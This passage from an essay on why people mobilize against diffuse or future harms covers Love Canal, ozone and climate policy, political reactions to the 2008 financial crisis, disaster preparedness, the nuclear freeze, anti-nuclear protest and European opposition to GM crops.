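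In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the state soon agreed to buy the 239 houses nearest the canal. Hundreds of families outside the fenced area could not sell their houses, and officials assured them that they were in no special danger. The families kept organizing. In May 1980, after the EPA announced that a small study had found chromosome damage in some residents, a crowd held two EPA officials in a house for several hours. Two days later President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed the remaining families to leave.

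The science was weak at that point. Reviewers criticized the chromosome study for having no proper control group, and researchers argued for years about how much illness the chemicals had caused. Responsibility was also less clear than the public story suggested, because the school board had built on land it knew to be contaminated. People mobilized anyway. They faced losing most of what they owned, and they had a plausible cause for the illness, a company they could name, and a government able to buy their houses.

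Love Canal therefore shows less about small, widely shared losses than its fame suggests. A few hundred families living on the same streets suffered large losses, much like workers at a closed factory. After 1978, the wider public knew Love Canal as an example of what could happen near a dump, and any town might have one. In December 1980 Congress created the Superfund program, which taxed oil and chemical companies to pay for cleaning up dumps and let the government recover costs from the companies responsible, even for waste they had buried legally decades before.

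### Ozone: few producers and a workable substitute

Damage to the ozone layer was harder to see than anything at Love Canal. The layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The harm was decades away, would affect everyone in the world, and had so far only been calculated.

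Consumers, however, had the product at home. Americans could easily stop buying spray deodorant without waiting for anyone else to act, and many did, which put pressure on the companies that sold it. Manufacturers switched to pumps and other propellants, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays. Much like the robins in *Silent Spring*, the spray can was a familiar symbol of a chemical process nobody could see.

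Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change, and the remaining negotiations took place mostly among scientists, diplomats and producers. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, supplied about a quarter and resisted regulation for years, but announced in 1986 that it would accept international limits. Its chemists had promising substitutes, but these would cost more than CFCs and so would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. A company with a head start on substitutes could expect to gain from limits that also applied to its rivals.

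In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station had been disappearing each spring. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase out CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so that they could not take over the market. A fund agreed in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

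Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without large crowds demanding it, and before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty was a success for policy more than for mobilization. The public had acted against CFCs in spray cans ten years earlier, when doing so took little effort, and by 1987 the agreement depended mainly on a few producers that could accept it.

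### Climate change: more victims, more losers from the remedy

Carbon dioxide, like CFCs, mixes through the whole atmosphere and does most of its damage later. But it comes from burning coal, oil and gas, which almost every industry and household relied on when governments began negotiating over emissions. People couldn't replace these fuels as easily as they could switch from aerosol sprays to pump-action deodorants. Millions of students around the world still joined strikes over climate change in September 2019. But people also mobilize against the remedies. When France raised fuel taxes in 2018, partly to cut emissions, protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country until the government dropped the next increase.

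*Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) tested whether people support climate policy more strongly after experiencing the damage themselves, using the timing of California fires and votes on costly climate-related ballot measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometers of a recent fire. The effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometers and, in Republican areas, at any distance.

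The harm from a wildfire is immediate, but its cause is not obvious. Californians could blame a burned town on climate change, poor forest management, or Pacific Gas and Electric, whose equipment started the 2018 fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Voters who already believed in climate change had an explanation ready and a ballot measure that matched it. *Silent Spring* had given its readers an explanation before the issue divided them by party. *Baptism by Wildfire* (2021), based on a survey of 1,042 Californians, gives more reason for hope, suggesting that personal experience of fire may narrow the gap between the parties over climate policy. This finding may not conflict with the ballot results, because those describe areas rather than individuals, and a survey respondent can favor a policy without paying for it.

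Many scholars think climate policy has moved slowly because countries free-ride, since each pays for its own emissions cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that the evidence for this is weak. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty to stop others from cheating. Their review of climate policies, archives and interviews with officials supports neither prediction. They think the main conflict is within countries, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

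American policy fits their account well. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again after Trump returned to office. Each reversal followed a change in the party in power, while other countries' behavior changed far too little to explain them.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that neither prediction follows from standard models of free-riding, so we cannot judge the models by those tests. Suppose cutting a ton of emissions prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $30 in the country making the cut. That country will make every cut that costs less than $30 a ton, even without a treaty and whatever other countries do. It will skip the cuts that cost between $30 and $100, which are the ones the world loses to free-riding. Seeing governments act alone therefore doesn't show that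 free-riding is unimportant.

In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied that the evidence for free-riding was still missing. Free-riding may well limit how much a government could gain from acting, but domestic conflict has often prevented even emissions cuts that would have left governments' own countries better off. The domestic conflict is also the one voters can see. A miner who expects to lose a job to a carbon tax faces a large, certain loss and can blame the government for it, whereas the people the tax would protect are numerous and scattered, and many of them are not yet born.

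### Which obstacles gave way

Pollution became easier to organize against mainly because its causes became clearer. Scientists did much of the work of identifying them, but the public responded mostly to dead robins, oiled beaches, spray cans and a map of sick children rather than to the chemistry. These symbols represented harms that people could not see, sometimes poorly. The poor fit mattered little as long as public anger led to laws broad enough to cover the invisible pollutants too.

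Lawmakers overcame the lack of a clear culprit by choosing whom to hold responsible. Every driver pollutes, but in 1970 Congress made the few companies that built the cars responsible for cutting emissions. This worked because engineers could fit a device to the exhaust that removed most of the harmful gases, and drivers hardly noticed. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, is the main product of burning fuel, and no comparably cheap device removes it. Blaming the oil companies has been easy, but it has not produced a remedy that voters don't have to pay for.

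Most people's individual losses from pollution stayed small, but Earth Day's organizers made it almost effortless for students to take part, and more people, such as Carson, Nelson and Gibbs, were willing to do far more than their share. Where pollution harmed fewer people more severely, the results were not always better. Morag Levine (1994) observed that regulation had reduced some widespread pollutants, including lead and carbon monoxide, but had done much less about toxic fumes around particular plants. Near Pittsburgh, people living by the Shenango coke works were still complaining about its emissions in 2008, and Undark reports that they felt no one else cared. They knew which plant to blame, but were too few to matter in a national election.

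Delay has been the hardest of the four obstacles to overcome. The movement of 1970 responded to air and water that were already dirty, and Love Canal's families acted once their children were ill. Only the ozone treaty dealt with a harm that lay mostly in the future, and it required the public to give up little more than one kind of spray can. Fires have moved some Californians to vote for costly climate measures, but mainly those who lived within a few kilometers of the flames and already accepted climate change as an explanation. When a danger has not yet hurt anyone, campaigners have to persuade people with forecasts or with smaller accidents that resemble the one they fear.

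## Financial crises: complex causes and public anger

Risky mortgage lending was another danger that few people organized against before it hurt them. So many people shared responsibility for the 2008 losses that economists still argue over who did most to cause them, but the public was furious anyway. Much of the anger was about the government's bank rescue, which was easier to see than the mortgage securities that had made it necessary.

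### One mortgage, many hands

Suppose that in 2006 a broker in Cleveland arranges a $200,000 mortgage for a bus driver. The driver can afford the payments for two years, while the interest rate is low, but not afterwards. The broker earns a fee when the driver signs and loses nothing if the driver later defaults. Neither is worried, because house prices have been rising for years and the driver expects to sell or refinance before the rate goes up.

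The lender sells the loan to an investment bank within weeks, so it also has little reason to care whether the driver can pay. In a process called securitization, the bank puts the loan into a $1 billion pool with 4,999 others and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims come in layers, and the lower layers take the first losses, so investors in the top 80 percent lose nothing until losses pass $200 million. A rating agency paid by the bank gives the top layer its highest grade, partly because its analysts assume that defaults will not surge in Cleveland and Phoenix at the same time.

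The lower layers are harder to sell, so the bank combines those from many pools into a new security, a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divides that into layers too. The agency gives most of the CDO the highest grade as well. The driver's payments may now go to a pension fund in Ohio and a bank in Germany, whose managers trusted the rating and never saw the loan file.

Many buyers of mortgage securities use borrowed money. A firm might hold $100 of them with $3 of its own money and $97 that it borrows overnight and renews each morning. If the securities lose 4 percent of their value, the firm's own money is gone. Lenders who fear this refuse to renew the loan, so the firm has to sell the securities quickly, which lowers the price for everyone else who holds them. This is how bad mortgages turned into a run on financial firms, including Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in September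 2008. Several state and federal agencies supervised parts of this chain, but none was responsible for all of it.

Everyone involved could blame someone else. The borrower trusted the broker, the lender had a willing buyer for the loan, and the investors had a credit rating. In Deborah Stone's terms, most of the harm was inadvertent, because people did not mean to cause a crash.

### The quiet years and the bailouts

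While house prices rose, almost nobody involved in mortgage lending had a complaint. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) note in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, a study of politics after financial crises, that borrowers, lenders and politicians have repeatedly shared an interest in letting debt grow before a crash. Community groups did campaign against abusive mortgages in the 1990s, and North Carolina restricted such loans in 1999, but in 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws of this kind. The campaigners wanted to protect borrowers from bad terms, and few people outside finance worried that the loans could bring down the banks.

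The bailouts were much easier to understand than the loans. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets. Voters flooded congressional offices with angry calls. The House rejected the plan on September 29 and passed a revised version four days later. Unlike a collateralized debt obligation, the plan had a named author, a well-publicized cost and a recorded vote. People could also make a specific demand by telling their representative to vote no.

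The rescue cost the public far less than the crash did. The Treasury eventually recovered more from the banks than it had invested in them, while American households lost over $10 trillion in wealth. But people could reasonably complain that the rescue was unfair. In late 2009, about a quarter of mortgages were larger than the value of the house, and most of those homeowners got much less help than the banks. Mian and colleagues connect this to Olson's theory, since big banks were organized and mortgage holders were not. In a 2012 version of the study, they found that creditors had used the political system more effectively to protect their interests.

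Two movements drew on this anger, the Tea Party on the right and Occupy Wall Street on the left. In February 2009 the television commentator Rick Santelli attacked a government plan to help struggling homeowners, asking whether Americans wanted to pay their neighbors' mortgages. Tea Party groups soon held rallies against bailouts and government spending. They also worked through Republican primaries and conventions, and in 2010 Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett, who had voted for the bank rescue. Occupy Wall Street began in September 2011, when protesters camped in a park in New York's financial district and blamed the banks and the richest 1 percent. Protesters set up similar camps in many other cities, but they did not agree on a list of demands or run candidates. Police cleared the New York camp after two months.

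Because so many people had contributed to the crisis, each movement could find a real culprit that matched what its members already believed. The Tea Party's success is consistent with the earlier finding that falling house prices helped conservative Republicans in seats their party already held. But the movement also drew on opposition to President Obama's health care law, so it was only partly a response to the crash. Voters who mainly blamed Wall Street had no obvious party to support. A Republican administration had proposed the rescue, and The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* points out that Obama appointed people who had advised Bill Clinton to support financial deregulation.

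### Elections after financial crises

The American reaction was part of a longer pattern. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the results of 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 with the dates of banking crises. Its figures for far-right parties start in 1919 because the researchers lacked good sources for classifying earlier parties.

Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote on average in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. The estimated increase is about 30 percent after accounting for economic growth and inflation, which would take a party from 6 percent of the vote to about 8. Some parties gained far more, such as the True Finns, who rose from 4.1 percent in 2007 to 19.1 percent in 2011. The far left had no comparable gain, even though a banking crisis might be expected to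 help parties that oppose capitalism.

The researchers tested whether any economic slump would have had the same effect by comparing banking-crisis recessions to ordinary recessions and to other slumps at least as deep. The table shows the estimated rise in the far-right vote share five years after each kind of downturn began, in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

| Downturn | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
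|---|---|---|---|
| Recession with a banking crisis | 33 | 38 | 36 |
| Ordinary recession | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Other severe slump | 12 | 26 | 29 |

Funke and colleagues conclude that financial crises differ politically from other downturns. Since 1950 the far right has clearly gained more from them than from ordinary recessions, but the evidence that it gains more than from other severe slumps is weaker. In the full sample, the gap between financial crises and other severe slumps is clear for the first four years, but by the fifth year the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference in any of the three periods. Some of the effect may come from how bad the economy gets.

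They offer three possible reasons why financial crises might differ from other slumps, but do not test them. Voters may see a banking crisis as an inexcusable result of policy failures and favoritism, while they excuse a slump that follows a war or an oil shock. They may resent bailouts, or conflict between lenders and borrowers may be unusually bitter. One result favors the first two explanations. Since 1950, the governing parties' vote share had fallen by about 7 log points by the third year after a financial crisis began, but had risen by about 9 after other severe slumps. People seem to support their government in a slump if they do not think it caused the slump.

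The average number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also rose, from about 1.2 per year before a crisis to nearly 3 afterwards. Most of the political effects faded within a decade, and the far right's gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year.

Mian and colleagues used a broader sample of about 70 countries, including poorer ones. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's rose by 8. The researchers counted the new government where one had taken over, so the drop was not just voters punishing whoever was in office during the crash. In surveys, fewer people described themselves as moderates after three of the four kinds of crisis studied. The evidence that parties moved further apart was weaker.

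Neither study measured whom voters blamed. Funke and colleagues observe that far-right politicians often blame minorities or foreigners, and they think this rhetoric is particularly attractive to voters after a crisis. If so, people can mobilize over a crisis without understanding it, because a politician can tell them whom to blame.

### Blaming a minority

In *Anti-Semitism and the Economic Crisis*, Malhotra and Margalit looked for this kind of misattribution by surveying Americans soon after the financier Bernard Madoff was arrested for running an enormous fraud. The fraud did not cause the financial crisis, but the two were in the news together, and many reports mentioned that Madoff was Jewish.

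When asked how much "the Jews" were to blame for the crisis, 24.6 percent of non-Jewish respondents answered a moderate amount or more. This figure needs caution because the question itself suggested that Jews as a group might be responsible, and the survey did not ask about any other ethnic group. *Response by Malhotra and Margalit to Their Critics* (2009) adds that respondents put much more blame on Wall Street, loose regulation and people who took out mortgages they could not afford.

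They consider the result of their experiment the main finding. Participants read one of three versions of a paragraph about Madoff's fraud, and then gave their views on tax breaks for big business to create jobs. Opposition was 10 percent among those whose version called him an "American investor", 17 percent among those whose version called him a "Jewish-American investor", and 14 percent among those whose version mentioned only that he gave to Jewish educational charities. The wording made no difference to Jewish participants, or to views on tax breaks for the middle class.

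One word describing a man who had little to do with the crisis therefore changed what some people wanted the government to do about business. The experiment did not measure whether anyone would act on that view. The Forward's *Antisemitism and This Recession* said that the antisemitism one might have expected in the downturn did not appear. It had appeared in France in the 1890s, during the Panama scandal. Malhotra and Margalit recall that cabinet ministers and hundreds of legislators took bribes, but public fury centered on two Jewish men who had distributed the money.

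### Why technical issues favor business

Public anger usually fades before governments settle the details of financial rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business tends to get its way when an issue is technical and voters are ignoring it. Politicians then depend on companies for expertise, and lobbyists meet little opposition. When voters start to follow the issue, politicians can lose votes by siding with companies, and business loses much of its advantage.

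Culpepper's argument implies that one of Olson's large groups may win without organizing, as long as politicians think it is watching. Scandals can get people's attention, and in *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news of bank scandals also changes what people want. In early 2020 they gave about 17,500 people in six countries one of several short news articles based on real reporting. The American scandal articles described how Wells Fargo had mistreated its customers, while a control group read ordinary business news about Office Depot. Participants then gave their views on policies such as jailing reckless bank executives and limiting bonuses.

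All five versions of the scandal story increased support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Describing an individual victim made little difference, which surprised Taeku Lee, one of the researchers. The combined effect was clear in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Britain or Switzerland. The researchers suggest that the Swiss trust their banks more, so they have less hidden resentment for a scandal to bring out.

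They repeated the experiment later that year with different scandals, and the effect fell to 0.06 points. It was clear in Australia, France and Britain, but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States, where the article was about Goldman Sachs. The researchers attribute the American result partly to the presidential election campaign. According to the project's report on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, anger helped produce the effect. But the effects are small, and the researchers measured opinions just after people read one article. Real scandals may have a larger effect because people hear about them for weeks, but a campaign by the banks may reduce that effect.

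### Dodd-Frank, before and after the anger

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest reform of American finance since the Great Depression, passed slowly despite anger at the banks. The House approved its version in December 2009, but Senate Republicans were still blocking the bill the following April, hoping to win concessions.

On April 27, 2010, Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours. Levin's staff had gone through about two million company emails and found employees mocking securities they were selling to clients. One was Timberwolf, a CDO that depended on mortgages like the bus driver's. When Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how it felt to learn that employees had called one of their products "a shitty deal", Viniar replied that this was unfortunate "to have on email".

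The filibuster collapsed almost at once, and Dodd-Frank became law in July. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, argue that the hearings gave journalists a clear story and made Goldman and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, the face of finance. Culpepper told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that Republicans still opposed the bill but did not want to defend Goldman on television. Culpepper also thinks the hearings led to tougher limits on banks trading for their own profit.

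The hearing probably affected the law's timing and strictness more than whether it passed. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and had written most of the bill before the hearing, and Republicans might have settled for a few concessions anyway. There was also no mass movement for the bill. The Tea Party was campaigning against big government, and Occupy began 14 months after the law passed. Politicians were responding to what voters might do in November, so public anger could influence the law even though few people had mobilized for it.

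The Dodd-Frank Act left hundreds of detailed rules for regulators to write, and most of the public had stopped paying attention by the time they did. One provision required banks that securitized mortgages to keep 5 percent of the risk, so that they would lose money on bad loans too. In 2011 regulators proposed exempting only very safe loans, generally those with a down payment of at least 20 percent. Lenders and builders objected, as did consumer and civil rights groups, who feared that poorer families would be unable to buy homes. The final rule, in 2014, dropped the down payment requirement and exempted most mortgages. Public inattention alone therefore doesn't explain why business got what it wanted.

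Banks also had allies in Congress, where the House voted on several measures to weaken the law. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen studied these votes in *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) and concluded that earlier research had underestimated how much political money reaches Congress. *Reform in retreat*, a study of press coverage of Dodd-Frank, found that journalists remained receptive to arguments for deregulation even after the crash. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks this helped, failed in 2023, though the old rules might not have saved it. Culpepper expects companies to gradually weaken any law passed after a scandal, and in 2026 cited the Trump administration's efforts to loosen banks' capital requirements as an example.

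Most of Dodd-Frank survived, which makes it unusual. Across many countries, Mian and colleagues found that financial rules changed very little on average in the five years after a banking crisis. The average change was 0.13 points on a 21-point scale of financial market freedom, where researchers normally count a one-point change as a reform. Some countries may still have made large reforms, because tightening in some would offset loosening in others. When the researchers counted big changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise to show whether crises made them more or less likely.

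Scandals also seem to have less political effect once voters have made up their minds. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of Culpepper and Lee's book on corporate scandals, contrasts Goldman with ExxonMobil. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had confirmed global warming decades earlier, but the revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy. Culpepper and Lee argue that the Goldman scandal had more effect because few voters had firm views on financial regulation in 2010, while most already had them on climate change. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31 percent of Democrats but only 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. If Culpepper and Lee are right, a scandal is most likely to produce a law if it comes before the parties have taken sides.

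## Disasters that have not happened: nuclear war, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Prevention has the added difficulty that voters cannot see the harm it avoided, so they cannot tell a precaution that worked from one that nobody needed. If American regulators had stopped the riskiest mortgages in 2004, the crash of 2008 might never have happened, but hardly anyone would have thanked them. Lenders and would-be homeowners would have remembered only the loans they lost. Yet large movements formed against nuclear war, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops before any of the catastrophes their members feared had happened.

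### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which is money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, which is money spent beforehand, for example on flood protection. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

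Preparedness nevertheless saved far more than it cost. By their estimate, raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, a saving of $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, with allowances for interest and for defenses wearing out, brings the total to about $15 per dollar. An extra dollar would probably save less than that, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. But a US Chamber of Commerce estimate cited in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) is similar, at $13. The government still shifted toward relief, spending 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election and only 5 cents before the 2004 one.

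Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that voters were crediting the wrong president or looking only at the last year before an election. They found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not preparedness spending or relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore have favored relief over preparedness partly because some relief was paid to individuals, and not only because it came after a disaster. The data cannot separate these explanations, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

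Prevention is popular when researchers ask people about it directly. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 Americans in which 69 percent would give prevention priority over relief and 20 percent preferred relief. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Raising taxes and cutting other programs to pay for prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as doing the same for relief. The respondents were not a random sample, and it is easy to approve of a hypothetical tax. But voters also passed 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that the researchers found from 1990 to 2022 (82 percent), compared with about 75 percent of similar referendums on all subjects.

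Both studies could be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear who paid for it. The survey told respondents what each governor had done, whereas few people learn who strengthened their levee. Attention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain such a drop.

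Voters may also have reason to be wary of politicians' motives. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters do not know those motives. Fully rational voters in the model usually re-elect incumbents even though they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

This is weak evidence about how voters respond to catastrophes they have never experienced. Floods recur, so people in a river town have seen one and expect federal money after the next. After a nuclear war, there might be no government left to send relief, so it would make no sense to prefer relief to prevention. Healy and Malhotra could estimate what preparedness saves only because disasters strike American counties every year. They also measured whether voters rewarded officials who had already acted, but a movement has to demand action from officials who have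 not.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because both countries would stop together, opponents could not easily dismiss the idea as surrender. Established peace groups, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, helped publish it. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* lists later endorsements from most major religious bodies, 25 national labor unions and the American Nurses Association. Like the schools on Earth Day in 1970, these organizations gave the campaign a ready-made audience.

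On June 12, 1982, between 500,000 and 1 million people marched through New York to Central Park, according to estimates in the Michigan Daily (1982). That fall, ten states voted on resolutions calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and all but Arizona approved them. Including city and county votes, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72 percent supported a freeze and 20 percent opposed it.

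Nuclear weapons had drawn little protest for much of the 1970s. The main change was in the government. President Reagan took office in 1981, began the largest peacetime military buildup in the country's history and was slow to start arms talks. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, recalls that Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress the United States might fire a nuclear weapon in Europe "for demonstrative purposes", and that the administration ordered cities to plan mass evacuations. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility. People who feared it now had an adversary in Washington to lobby or vote against, and specific new weapons to oppose, such as the MX, a long-range missile.

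Politicians also disagreed in public about the remedy. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, proposed an immediate freeze. A rival resolution, which Reagan endorsed, called for both sides to cut their forces to equal levels before freezing them. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982) reports that in August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 for language in line with Reagan's position.

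Public support for a freeze depended on whether people thought it would give the Soviets an advantage. In a June 1982 poll described in the Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), 72 percent favored a freeze, but only 30 percent would have favored one that did. Critics said that it would. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that the Soviets were already ahead, that a freeze would lock in their lead, and that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace since 1945. It also argued that a freeze would be nearly impossible to verify. Lowenthal and Freedman agreed that production would be hard to monitor, but thought missile deployments and full flight tests would be much easier. Supporters of the freeze replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so it was a good time to stop.

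The absence of a nuclear war since then does not settle the argument, because we would expect it whether deterrence worked, protest made leaders more careful, or the danger was smaller than either side thought.

### Whether the freeze changed arms policy

The campaign did not win a freeze. The House passed a weakened, nonbinding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to fund immediate production of the MX missile. But a Senate subcommittee had already voted 9 to 0 against funding the missile in March 1982, because the administration had not decided where to base it.

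Wittner argues that the movement's larger success was with Reagan. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Cortright, who led a disarmament group at the time, also credits the movement with creating the political climate for such agreements.

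Griffith (2025), in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, Stephanie Freeman's history of the antinuclear movement, thinks this exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan wanted to eliminate those missiles, not just freeze them. To have something to trade away, he first stationed hundreds of new American missiles in Europe, which the activists had opposed.

There is better evidence that the freeze movement affected Reagan's timing and tone than that it affected the treaty's terms. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw the movement as a serious threat in the 1984 election, and he ran a government-wide effort to counter it. That effort may have made the movement look less representative. In a poll for TIME after the 1982 referendums, 54 percent of Americans said the movement mostly involved people who had often protested before.

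### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

Opponents of nuclear power had an easier target, because each reactor had a specific site. When construction began in 1975 at Wyhl, a village in southwestern West Germany, local winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would shade their vineyards. Police cleared protesters from the site, but about 28,000 people came back days later, and some of them occupied it for months. The utility never built the plant. In 1977 police arrested 1,414 people at a reactor site in Seabrook, New Hampshire. The following year Austrians voted, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to switch on a finished reactor.

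All of this happened before the first famous accident at a nuclear power plant. But opposition was often weak outside the places chosen for reactors. In 1976 Californians voted about two to one against an initiative to restrict nuclear power, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It released little radiation, and later studies found no clear increase in illness, but about 140,000 people left their homes. That May at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington, and in September nearly 200,000 rallied in New York. In the mid-1970s far more Americans had supported building more reactors than opposed it. Support fell sharply after the accident, and by the mid-1980s most Americans were opposed.

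The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 did more to change policy in western Europe. In the weeks that followed, West German parents kept their children out of sandboxes and farmers plowed under contaminated vegetables. The Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government, voted that summer to abandon it within ten years. In Italy, between 70 and 80 percent of voters backed three antinuclear referendum questions in 1987, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors. Austria's vote on nuclear power, held before the accidents, had been almost a tie.

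The accidents therefore enlarged a movement that already existed. Residents' groups and environmental organizations had spent years explaining what might go wrong, so they were ready to explain the accidents when they happened. Experts had also been arguing in public. A 1975 American government study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers objected that it understated the uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary two months before Three Mile Island. In 1976, three engineers had resigned from General Electric, a leading reactor maker, to campaign against nuclear power.

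Construction also slowed for economic reasons. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, largely because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and building costs soared. In France, tens of thousands of people demonstrated against a reactor in 1977 and one protester died, but the government built it and dozens of others. French opponents could point to the same danger and had sites to occupy, but they had fewer ways to stop a centralized state whose main parties supported the program.

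Critics think the anti-nuclear movement feared the wrong source of power. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971, mostly by replacing coal, whose smoke kills people every day. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that closing reactors in Germany after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Defenders reply that many campaigners wanted lower energy use and more renewable power, not more coal. They add that a rare accident can make a whole region uninhabitable, and that nobody in 1975 could have known how few accidents there would be. The critics have the stronger case where coal was the alternative. But the movement could have been wrong to oppose nuclear power and still right that experts were overconfident.

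### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In late 1996, Europe began importing American soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive its own weedkiller. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not avoid them. That March, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. Genetic engineering had nothing to do with the disease, but the admission had made official promises about food much harder to believe.

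Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and small farmers' unions already had members and campaigning experience. Activists protested at ports and pulled up test crops in Britain and France. In April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops. Shoppers could take part by buying another brand, and several British supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999. The chains had little reason to resist, because the new soybeans made weeding easier for farmers but brought shoppers no improvement they could see in price or taste. GM food lacked the "ordinary winners" who make it risky for politicians to oppose automation.

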